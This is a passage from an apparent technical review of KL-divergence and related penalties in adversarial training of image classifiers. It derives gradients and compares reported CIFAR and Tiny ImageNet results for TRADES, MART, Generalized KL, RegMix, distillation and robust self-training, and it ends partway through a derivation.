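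The clean logits affect the penalty in two ways, because p supplies both the weights of the average and the numerator of each ratio. Raising zⱼ increases p(j) at the rate p(j)[1 − p(j)] and lowers every other p(i) at the rate p(i)p(j). Combining these rates with the derivative of p log(p/q) gives

∂KL/∂zⱼ = p(j) { log [p(j)/q(j)] − KL(p‖q) }

The gradient is positive for labels whose extra surprise is above the average. For "cat" it is 0.9 × (0.405 − 0.226) = +0.161, and for "dog" it is 0.1 × (−1.386 − 0.226) = −0.161. Descent therefore lowers the clean "cat" logit and raises the clean "dog" logit, which makes the clean prediction less confident.

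The same gradient has a second form, which Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, use as the starting point for a new loss:

∂KL/∂zⱼ = Σₖ p(j) p(k) [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]

For each pair of labels, the bracket is the clean logit gap minus the perturbed one, and the weight is the product of the two clean probabilities. The running example has only one pair, so the calculation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.197 − 0.405) = 0.161.

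In TRADES, the clean cross-entropy opposes this part of the penalty. If the photograph shows a cat, the cross-entropy's gradient on the clean "cat" logit is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the total is −0.1 + 0.161β. This is positive for every β above 0.62 and reaches +0.87 at β = 6, so gradient descent lowers the logit. Lower confidence does not by itself change the predicted label, but it is one way a large β could reduce clean accuracy.

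These figures do not determine exactly where the two predictions will end up, because both come from the same network and most parameters affect both. For example, the last layer adds the same constant to the "cat" logit of every image. The penalty's gradient for that constant is the sum of the two "cat" entries, −0.300 + 0.161 = −0.139, so gradient descent increases the constant and makes both predictions more confident. Other parameters affect the two predictions differently, and changing them can bring the predictions closer together.

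### How the balance depends on confidence

The next table gives the gradient on the "cat" logit for five pairs of predictions, with the arguments in both orders. The "dog" entries have the opposite signs.

| Clean p | Perturbed q | KL(p‖q): perturbed | KL(p‖q): clean | KL(q‖p): perturbed | KL(q‖p): clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.300 | +0.161 | −0.430 | +0.300 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.976, 0.024) | +0.076 | −0.135 | +0.035 | −0.076 |
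| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | −0.100 | +0.099 | −0.099 | +0.100 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.399 | +0.006 | −1.560 | +0.399 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.001, 0.999) | −0.899 | +0.819 | −0.009 | +0.899 |

In the second row, the perturbation made the classifier more confident, so the penalty also increases the clean prediction's confidence. The clean prediction moves towards the perturbed one in every row. When the two predictions are close, as in the third row, the gradients are almost equal and opposite for either order of the divergence's arguments.

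KL(p‖q) hardly changes a clean prediction that is already very confident. In the fourth row, the weight p(j)p(k) is only 0.001, so nearly all the correction goes to the perturbed prediction. This effect weakens when the perturbed prediction is confidently wrong, because the clean gradient grows without limit as the difference between the logit gaps increases, while the perturbed gradient stays below 1. With p = (0.9, 0.1), the clean gradient becomes larger once q gives "cat" a probability below about 0.0004.

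### Stopping the gradient on the clean side

A stop-gradient on p removes the clean gradient and leaves the perturbed gradient q − p unchanged. The clean prediction is then a fixed target within each update, although it still changes between updates as the shared parameters change.

With a stop-gradient on the clean prediction, a KL penalty and a cross-entropy penalty have the same gradients. Without it, they can have opposite effects on the clean prediction. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) writes the TRADES penalty as a cross-entropy and uses the chain rule to split its gradient into two parts, each with one prediction frozen. In the running example, the gradient through the clean prediction is −0.09 × 0.405 = −0.036 for the "cat" logit, so the cross-entropy penalty would make the clean prediction slightly more confident. The KL penalty's gradient for the same logit is +0.161,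 which makes the clean prediction less confident.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, argue that the clean-side gradient is harmful. They call the change to the perturbed side "purification" and the change to the clean side "corruption", because corruption moves a good description of the image towards one that an attack has distorted. Most of their experiments penalise the distance between the network's internal representations of the two images, rather than between its predictions. With gradients through both sides, the penalty and the classification loss had opposing gradients for more than 40% of the parameters. This conflict was also strong when they trained with only the corruption half, but it was reduced when they trained with only the purification half.

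Reducing the conflict between the two gradients did not reliably improve accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stop-gradient raised their average cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% to 45.21%. Stop-gradient improved both accuracies in only two of the four combinations of network and data that Waseda and colleagues tried.

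They attribute the failures to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images. Clean and perturbed images have different averages, and stop-gradient lets their representations drift further apart, so shared averages fit both badly. With separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image during training, stop-gradient raised clean accuracy in all four combinations, by 1.1 to 5.2 points, and changed robust accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.3 points.

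Waseda and colleagues also applied their changes to TRADES, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

Stop-gradient raised the modified version's clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4 points. This fits the idea that the clean-side gradient lowers clean accuracy, but it doesn't show what stop-gradient would do to TRADES alone, because the modified version also trains on the labels of the perturbed images and puts the perturbed prediction first in the KL term.

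### Swapping the arguments

Swapping the arguments swaps the two kinds of gradient. For KL(q‖p), the gradient on the clean logits is p − q, and the gradient on the perturbed logits comes from the gap differences, now weighted by q's probabilities.

The gradient on a very confident clean prediction is then no longer small. In the fourth row of the gradient table, it rises about sixtyfold, from 0.006 to 0.399. A training method that uses KL(q‖p) without a stop-gradient therefore lowers the confidence of its best clean predictions much more strongly whenever an attack moves them.

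With a stop-gradient on p, the swapped order has a different weakness. In the last row, the perturbed prediction gives the wrong label a probability of 0.999, yet its gradient is only −0.009, compared with −0.899 for KL(p‖q). The network therefore receives almost no correction where the attack has done the most damage. A cross-entropy term on the perturbed image, such as the one in Waseda and colleagues' modified TRADES, supplies the missing correction because its gradient stays large until the prediction is right.

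The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same weakness. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives its gradient with respect to the second set of logits, and the weights are again products of q's probabilities. When q is confidently wrong, those products are close to zero.

### KL divergence as a squared error plus a cross-entropy

The clean-side gradient, a weighted sum of differences, is what one gets by differentiating a weighted sum of squared differences. The perturbed-side gradient is that of a cross-entropy with p as a soft label, meaning a label that spreads its probability over several classes. Cui, Tian and colleagues combined the two in the decoupled KL loss:

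(α/4) Σⱼ Σₖ sg[p(j)p(k)] · { (zⱼ − zₖ) − sg(z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) }² − β Σⱼ sg[p(j)] log q(j)

Here sg marks a stop-gradient, and α and β weight the two terms. This β is separate from the weight in TRADES. Gradients reach the clean logits only through the squared error and the perturbed logits only through the cross-entropy. The theorem states that, for α = β = 1, the loss has the same gradients as KL(p‖q) with respect to both sets of logits. The factor of ¼ cancels a 2 from the double sum, which counts each pair of labels twice, and another 2 from differentiating the square.

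Cui, Tian and colleagues call the two losses equivalent, and a gradient step on either one does change the network in the same way, but their values differ. In the running example, the decoupled loss is 0.696 (0.144 from the squared-error term and 0.551 from the cross-entropy), while KL(p‖q) is 0.226. When p = q, the KL divergence is zero, but the decoupled loss equals the entropy of p.

Their second derivatives differ too. Along the clean "cat" logit, the KL divergence in the example has a curvature of −0.039, while the squared error has a curvature of +0.09 because the stop-gradient holds its weights constant. An optimiser that used curvature would treat the two losses differently, but ordinary gradient descent would treat them the same.

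The theorem is useful in practice because it splits the penalty into parts that researchers can adjust separately: α, β, the weights on the pairs, and the choice of which side each term may change. It gives no reason to prefer KL divergence to other penalties. It also doesn't imply that an ordinary squared error between the predictions could replace KL divergence, a proposal discussed in a later section. The theorem's squared error compares gaps between logits, uses weights that change with p, and accounts for only one side of the gradient.

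### The Generalized KL loss

Cui and colleagues make two changes to the decoupled loss. The first removes the stop-gradient from z′ in the squared error, so this term changes both the clean and the perturbed logits. With the original weights and α = β = 1, the gradient on the perturbed "cat" logit in the running example goes from −0.300 to −0.461, and the gradient on the clean logit stays at +0.161.

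The motive for this change comes mainly from knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher's prediction takes the place of p, and because the teacher is fixed, the original squared error has no effect on training. In TRADES, both the clean and the perturbed prediction already receive gradients, so the change probably matters less there.

The second change by Cui and colleagues raises each weight p(j)p(k) to a power γ between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. For two labels with p = (0.9, 0.1), the weight is 0.09, and for p = (0.999, 0.001) it is 0.001, a ratio of about 90. With γ = 0.4, the weights become 0.38 and 0.063, a ratio of about six. Images with confident predictions therefore count for much more in the squared error than in KL divergence, and the loss protects confident clean predictions less than KL(p‖q) does.

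They also replace each image's own p in the weights with the average prediction for all training images with the same correct label. Suppose the classifier gives a difficult photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". The image's own weights are 0.08 for the cat–dog pair, 0.08 for dog–truck and 0.01 for cat–truck, so the dog–truck gap counts eight times as much as the cat–truck gap, even though neither dog nor truck is correct. If the average prediction for cat images is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the new weights, in the same order, are 0.12, 0.0075 and 0.04, and the two pairs that include "cat" count most. This requires storing one average prediction per class, which adds very little computation.

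The published pseudocode also divides the squared error by the sum of the weights. At γ = 1, the weights for each image add up to 1, so the division only averages over the batch. At lower values of γ, they add up to more than 1, and the division also limits the overall size of the term.

### Which change produces the gain

Cui and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Their baseline was a strengthened TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training and gradually increases the attack radius. They measured all robust accuracies using AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

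| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL loss | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Gradients through both sides of the squared error | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with smoothed weights from each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| The same, with smoothed weights averaged by class | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows have identical gradients in theory, so the differences between them, 0.33 points in clean accuracy and 0.09 in robust accuracy, give a rough idea of the noise. Letting gradients through both sides adds 0.15 and 0.22 points, not much more than this noise.

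Smoothing the weights accounts for most of the robustness gain, adding 1.28 of the 1.62 points, while averaging by class adds 0.21. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) had no row for smoothed weights from individual images, so they attributed the whole last increase to class information. They smoothed the weights differently, by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the class averages. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the averages unsmoothed, the full method had a clean accuracy of 59.99%, below the KL baseline, and a robust accuracy of 31.35%. At a temperature of 4, it reached the figures in the last row.

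Setting γ = 0 gives every pair of labels the same weight, so neither the image's prediction nor its class average affects the weights. With equal weights, clean accuracy was 67.99% and robust accuracy was 30.98%, both higher than with KL divergence. When class weights are used, increasing γ up to 0.4 raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. At γ = 0.5, both accuracies are lower than at 0.4.

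The clean-accuracy gain in the table is uncertain, because two other tables in the same paper list the full method's clean accuracy as 63.40%, with the same AutoAttack result of 31.91%. If 63.40% is correct, the gain over KL divergence is 0.5 points instead of 2.9.

### Coefficients and tuning

The new loss has more settings than KL divergence, and some of its advantage could come from tuning them. Cui and colleagues take 5 as the usual weight for a KL penalty. By the theorem, this corresponds to β = 5 and α/4 = 1.25. They kept β at 5 but set α/4 to 5, which makes the squared error four times as strong as in the KL penalty.

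| Setting | Values tried | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| α/4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 67.52%, 66.26%, 65.76%, 65.14% | 31.29%, 31.33%, 31.91%, 31.64% |
| β | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 66.13%, 66.31%, 66.00%, 65.76% | 30.95%, 31.33%, 31.57%, 31.91% |
| γ, with class weights | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 67.99%, 66.69%, 65.80%, 65.76%, 63.57% | 30.98%, 31.23%, 31.59%, 31.91%, 31.80% |

The published version has the highest robust accuracy in every row, and picking the best of several similar runs tends to overstate a result by a few tenths of a point. But even the worst setting in the table has robust accuracy 0.66 points above the KL baseline, so selection among these settings cannot explain the whole gain.

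The larger coefficient is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every run in the sweep over α/4 used smoothed class weights and a value of at least 3, which is more than twice the value that matches KL divergence. An experiment with KL's original weights and a larger α would separate the effect of the stronger squared error from that of the smoother weights.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from a weakness in the test. The new loss gained 0.7 points over TRADES under 20-step PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. When a network only hides its gradients, its lead usually shrinks under a stronger attack. The lead was between 0.8 and 1.7 points under AutoAttack at six radii from 2/255 to 12/255.

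### Results on CIFAR-10 and with generated images

A WRN-34-10 trained with the new loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 84.80% clean accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy. An earlier method that also perturbs the network's weights was 0.6 points more accurate on clean images, at 85.36%, but 0.9 points less robust, at 56.17%.

Cui and colleagues also trained on millions of images generated by a diffusion model. They kept the code and settings of an existing method and replaced only its KL loss. This makes the comparison more informative than one between different training recipes, although the new loss has extra coefficients.

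| Data | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated images | KL divergence | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated images | Generalized KL | 92.16% | 67.75% |
| CIFAR-100 and 50 million generated images | KL divergence | 72.58% | 38.83% |
| CIFAR-100 and 50 million generated images | Generalized KL | 73.65% | 39.37% |

Robust accuracy rises by 0.44 and 0.54 points, about a third of the gain in the CIFAR-100 ablation. Clean accuracy rises by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and falls by 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Generated data raises robust accuracy far more than the new loss does. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 trained with generated images and ordinary KL divergence is ten points more robust than a larger network trained with the new loss and no generated images.

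### RegMix and KL divergence in both orders

Adding KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) also gives both predictions both kinds of gradient. In the running example, the sum's gradient is −0.730 on the perturbed "cat" logit and +0.461 on the clean one. The Generalized KL loss gives the perturbed prediction both kinds as well, but the clean prediction still receives only the squared-error kind.

Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, use KL divergence in both orders for fast adversarial training, which saves time by taking only one or two attack steps per image. Their baseline, FGSM-PGK, penalises the squared distance between the predictions at the start and the end of the attack. A squared distance gives these two predictions equal and opposite gradients. Liu and Ojha wanted one of them to do more of the moving, so they replaced it with

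α KL(final‖initial) + β KL(initial‖final)

with α about twice as large as β. A second version adds γ KL(final‖clean), which brings in the prediction for the unmodified image. All the predictions receive gradients.

One could also get unequal weighting without KL divergence by splitting the squared distance into two terms, each with a stop-gradient on one prediction, and weighting them separately. The program may not compute the KL terms in the order the formula shows, because Liu and Ojha call the second distribution in each term the target, whereas PyTorch's KL function uses "target" for the distribution that mathematical notation puts first.

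| ResNet-18 trained with | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGK (squared distance) | 81.58% | 49.51% | 56.27% | 26.86% |
| RegMix, two KL terms | 81.43% | 49.73% | 56.08% | 27.27% |
| RegMix, with the clean prediction | 80.08% | 49.86% | 53.57% | 27.42% |

Under AutoAttack, the full method gains 0.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on CIFAR-100, but it loses 1.5 and 2.7 points of clean accuracy. Its gain on CIFAR-10 is 1.4 points under ten-step PGD, so most of that improvement disappears under the stronger attack. The weights α, β and γ were 50, 20 and 20 on CIFAR-10 but 1,200, 700 and 700 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that they would need to be tuned separately for a new data set.

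On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, RegMix improved stability more than peak robustness. At their best checkpoints, FGSM-PGK had 52.36% robust accuracy and the full method had 53.04%. By the end of training, FGSM-PGK's robust accuracy had fallen to 40.25%, while RegMix's had not fallen. Liu and Ojha also report better protection against larger perturbations, but the AutoAttack results for the larger network do not support this. At a radius of 16/255, FGSM-PGK's best checkpoint had 34.81% robust accuracy, slightly more than the full method's 34.59%.

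## Choosing what the perturbed prediction should match

Every penalty on the perturbed prediction q pulls it towards a target distribution. Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label, which gives one class a probability of 1. VAT and TRADES use the classifier's own clean prediction p. Other methods use the prediction of a second network, called the teacher.

The choice matters most when the classifier is wrong about the original photograph. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, but the clean prediction is (0.2, 0.8) for "cat" and "dog". A perturbation changes the prediction to q = (0.3, 0.7), and a teacher predicts (0.7, 0.3) for the original photograph. The table shows the gradient of KL(target‖q) with respect to the perturbed "cat" logit. This gradient is q's probability of "cat" minus the target's, and training raises the logit when the gradient is negative.

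| Target | Distribution | Gradient on the "cat" logit | Cat–dog logit gap at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | (1, 0) | −0.7 | None |
| Own clean prediction | (0.2, 0.8) | +0.1 | −1.39 |
| Teacher's prediction | (0.7, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.85 |

If a classifier mislabels a clean photograph of a cat, using its own clean prediction as the target teaches it to make "cat" less likely. The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives the same wrong prediction throughout the perturbation set. This stability does not improve robust accuracy, because an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack already counts as a failure.

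TRADES relies on its other term, the clean cross-entropy, to correct this. That term has a gradient of −0.8 on the clean "cat" logit here, so it pushes the clean prediction towards "cat", and the target moves with it. The correction fails on images that the network never learns to classify, and unlabelled images have no cross-entropy term.

### MART: more weight on uncertain and wrong predictions

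Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training (MART) treats misclassified images differently. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), Zou, Wang and colleagues observed that adversarial examples are defined only for images the classifier gets right, but training always includes some it gets wrong. They varied only the treatment of the misclassified images. Changing how the inner search perturbed these images had almost no effect on the final robustness, but changing their loss in the outer step had a large effect.

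MART therefore keeps the usual search, PGD on the cross-entropy with the correct label, and changes the loss:

−log q(y) − log[1 − max over k ≠ y of q(k)] + λ · KL(p‖q) · [1 − p(y)]

The first two terms compare the perturbed prediction with the label. The second adds a penalty when some wrong class has a high probability. The last term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by one minus the probability of the correct label on the clean input.

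A clean probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1, and one of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.8. In the running example, where the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.226 and contributes 0.023λ to the MART loss. If a cat photograph moves from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 0.044 and contributes 0.036λ. The first photograph's divergence term is five times as large as the second's in TRADES, but smaller than the second's in MART.

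MART strengthens the KL term where its target is least reliable, and it depends on the label terms to supply the right answer. *A3T* (2022) describes the result as surrounding a misclassified image with samples of both its true class and the wrongly predicted one. For example, suppose a cat image has a clean prediction fixed at 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", with λ = 5. With only these two labels, the label terms have a gradient of −2[1 − q(cat)] on the perturbed "cat" logit, and the KL term has a gradient of 5 × 0.8 × [q(cat) − 0.2]. They cancel when q(cat) is about 0.47, which still leaves "dog" narrowly ahead. In a real network the clean prediction would also change, so the final answer could be better or worse.

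MART looked strong in 2020 but did less well in later tests. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained the same WRN-28-10 network on CIFAR-10 with each loss. They attacked the resulting networks with two of AutoAttack's components and MultiTargeted, which together give nearly the same figures as the full AutoAttack.

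| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, with 500,000 extra images | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

When trained without extra images, MART is as robust as TRADES but less accurate on clean images. With extra images, it is no more robust than ordinary adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead weak attacks so that they miss adversarial examples that still exist. One large MART network had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

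### Why a soft target has a finite optimum

A hard label and a soft target also differ in where they leave the logits. For a fixed target t, the gradient of KL(t‖q) vanishes only when q = t. Softmax makes the ratio q(i)/q(j) equal to the exponential of the gap between the two logits, so the best gap between labels i and j is

log [t(i)/t(j)]

For a target of (0.9, 0.1), this is 2.20. Training raises a smaller gap and lowers a larger one.

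A hard label has t(j) = 0 for every wrong class, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. With two labels, the loss is log[1 + exp(−gap)], which is 0.105 at a gap of 2.20, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. A network that already has the right answer can therefore keep reducing its loss by enlarging its logits without changing any decision. Large logits made PGD's gradients vanish in Croce and Hein's tests.

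Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove both results as a lemma and suggest that the finite optimum makes the training problem smoother. The benefit depends on the target staying fixed and moderately uncertain. In TRADES, the target is the clean prediction, and the cross-entropy with a hard label keeps pushing it towards certainty. If a teacher gives one of two labels a probability of 0.999999, the best gap is 13.8, which in practice is hardly different from using a hard label.

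### Learning from a robust teacher

Researchers first used knowledge distillation to compress a large teacher network into a small student. Goldblum and colleagues adapted it to robustness in adversarially robust distillation (ARD), with the loss

(1 − α) · CE(p, y) + α τ² · KL(t‖q)

Here t is the robust teacher's prediction for the original image, and q is the student's prediction for an image perturbed to attack the student. The temperature τ divides the logits in the KL term before softmax. At τ = 2, for example, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25). The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients that result.

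A student needs to train on perturbed images to become robust, even when its teacher is robust. Melis and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-10 to match a teacher with 42.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. A student trained to match the teacher on clean images alone had a robust accuracy of 0.52%. Another, trained to reproduce the teacher's clean-image predictions when given perturbed versions of those images, reached 41.64%. The teacher's soft labels on clean images evidently contain very little information about how to resist an attack.

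A more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that the student cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and all 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. For the larger WRN-34-10, the number was 1,559. A strong teacher may classify such an image confidently by using a feature that the student cannot represent. The student can then match the teacher only by memorising noise in that image.

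Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer student network that can't detect one of the features the teacher uses. If the teacher is confident on images with that feature, its predictions produce almost the same gradients as hard labels, and the student's robust error stays near 50% or above. If the teacher is uncertain on those images, the error approaches zero. The proof assumes that the student can't detect the feature, so it doesn't show that real students fail for this reason.

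Their experiments support this. They compared two public teachers under five distillation methods and measured each teacher's average entropy on the hard images (the maximum for ten classes is 2.303). Students of the confident teacher (entropy 0.059) averaged 40.68% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of the uncertain one (entropy 1.882) averaged 50.59%. The choice of teacher made more difference than the choice of method. The teachers also differed in architecture and training, but the pattern held across a wider collection of public models, where the teacher's robust accuracy correlated negatively with the student's. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) varied confidence more directly, by interpolation, and found that more confident soft labels made students less stable and more prone to overfitting.

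### Soft targets in certified training

Melis and colleagues use a teacher to train networks whose robustness a program can prove. Ordinary adversarial training tends to produce networks that are hard to verify. When the researchers ran a verifier on their robust teachers, it could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Certified training usually adds a loss from interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts from each pixel's allowed range and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could reach. At the last layer, it subtracts the highest possible logit for each other label from the lowest possible logit for the correct one, which gives a worst-case gap. The cross-entropy at these gaps is an upper bound on the loss under any allowed change. The bound is loose because IBP assumes that all units can reach their extremes at once, and training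 on it alone greatly reduces clean accuracy.

The new method, AD-CERT, mixes this bound with robust distillation:

(1 − α) · KL(t‖q) + α · IBP loss

An earlier method, MTL-IBP, has the same form but uses a hard label on the perturbed image in place of the KL term. Comparing the two comes closest to testing the effect of the soft target. The table also includes CC-DIST, from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), in which the student matches the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which the verifier proved the answer correct under every allowed change.

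| Data and radius | MTL-IBP (hard label) | CC-DIST (features) | AD-CERT (soft target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82%, 64.41% | 81.55%, 64.60% | 79.21%, 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28%, 35.41% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97%, 27.73% | 43.78%, 27.88% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

The soft target adds 0.4 to 0.7 points of certified accuracy over the hard label. This is consistent with the argument about finite optima, but the gains are small. The MTL-IBP figures also come from an earlier benchmark study, so differences in tuning could account for part of the improvement. SortNet, a specialised architecture, does better than all three at 8/255, with 40.39%.

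Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST in their own set-up, with the same teacher and settings as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%, a gap of 5.40 points. Most of that gap is probably due to the set-up, since De Palma reported 64.60% for CC-DIST.

### Guidance from a normally trained network

A robust student can gain clean accuracy from a teacher that isn't robust, because a network trained without attacks is usually more accurate on clean images. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT; Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks together. The guide is trained only on clean images, using their labels. The robust network receives only perturbed images and learns to match the guide's logits for the clean versions, with no label loss of its own. The matching term also updates the guide, which can therefore learn decision boundaries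 that the robust network is able to match.

The table gives AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10 networks, with a ResNet-18 as the guide.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT with the TRADES penalty, weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

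LBGAT is as robust as TRADES, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Adding the TRADES penalty to LBGAT increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

The matching term is a squared error between logits. When Cui, Liu and colleagues replaced it with KL divergence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD fell from 57.55% to 56.10%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial logit pairing also used a squared error between logits and failed badly, so the source of the target seems to matter more here than how its difference from the prediction is measured. Giving the robust network its own label loss lowered robust accuracy further, to 55.50%.

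### Unlabelled images and robust self-training

The KL penalty can use unlabelled photographs, as in virtual adversarial training (VAT), because KL(p‖q) contains no label. But without a label, nothing corrects a wrong clean prediction, and the penalty stabilises the network's current prediction whether or not it is right.

Robust self-training (Carmon et al.) adds the missing correction by using an ordinary classifier's guessed labels in the TRADES loss. The cross-entropy term keeps the clean prediction close to the guessed label, and the KL term keeps the perturbed prediction close to the clean one.

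In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue that targets from an ordinary model can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy. They study a case where a perfect model exists, unlike the striped example used to motivate TRADES, in which no classifier could be both accurate and robust. They show that adversarial training can still raise the clean error because the data are limited.

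Their example is a linear model with three weights, whose output is the weighted sum of three inputs. The true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training point is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight at 1. Among all the models that fit, training picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with output 1 forces the first two weights to add up to 1, so the smallest solution becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the second input varies more than the first in real data, with variances of 4 and 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 1.25, even though the extra point is correctly labelled.

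Self-training replaces the preference for small weights with a preference for agreeing with the ordinary model on unlabelled inputs. Among models that fit both points, the one whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's has weights (0.8, 0.2, 1) and an error of only 0.2. The general proof likewise moves the ordinary model to the nearest model that satisfies all the constraints. This can't take it further from the true model, which also satisfies them. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the self-trained model's clean error is therefore never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

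Neural networks don't meet those conditions, but the CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion. Raghunathan and colleagues used a WRN-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled photographs and a 20-step attack.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
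| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty only | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, ordinary adversarial loss | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The method in the fifth row is an extension of VAT that makes predictions on the unlabelled images stable without guessing their labels. Guessing the labels of the same images adds 6.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.6 points of robust accuracy, so most of the benefit comes from a better target.

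Robust self-training recovers more than half, but not all, of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. In further experiments, adversarial training lost less clean accuracy as the number of labelled images grew, which fits the explanation that the loss comes from limited data.

The robustness gain also remains under a stronger attack. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% robust accuracy for their network, and Croce and Hein measured 59.53% with the stronger AutoAttack, still 6.5 points above the original TRADES network. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points for ordinary adversarial training and 7.5 for TRADES, whereas switching between the two losses changed it by only about one point.

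## The objection that the penalty smooths too much, and other measures

Even a perfect target for a clean photograph can be wrong for an altered copy. Suppose 90% of people say a blurry photograph shows a cat, but only 70% say so after a small alteration. Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES still push the classifier to make the same prediction for both. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this smooths the classifier too much and causes part of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

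### A perfect classifier that fails the test

Let r be the true label distribution at x, r′ the true label distribution at a changed input x′, and q the classifier's prediction at x′. Pang and colleagues write the aim of ordinary adversarial training as minimising

robust loss = E[ max over x′ of KL(r‖q) ]

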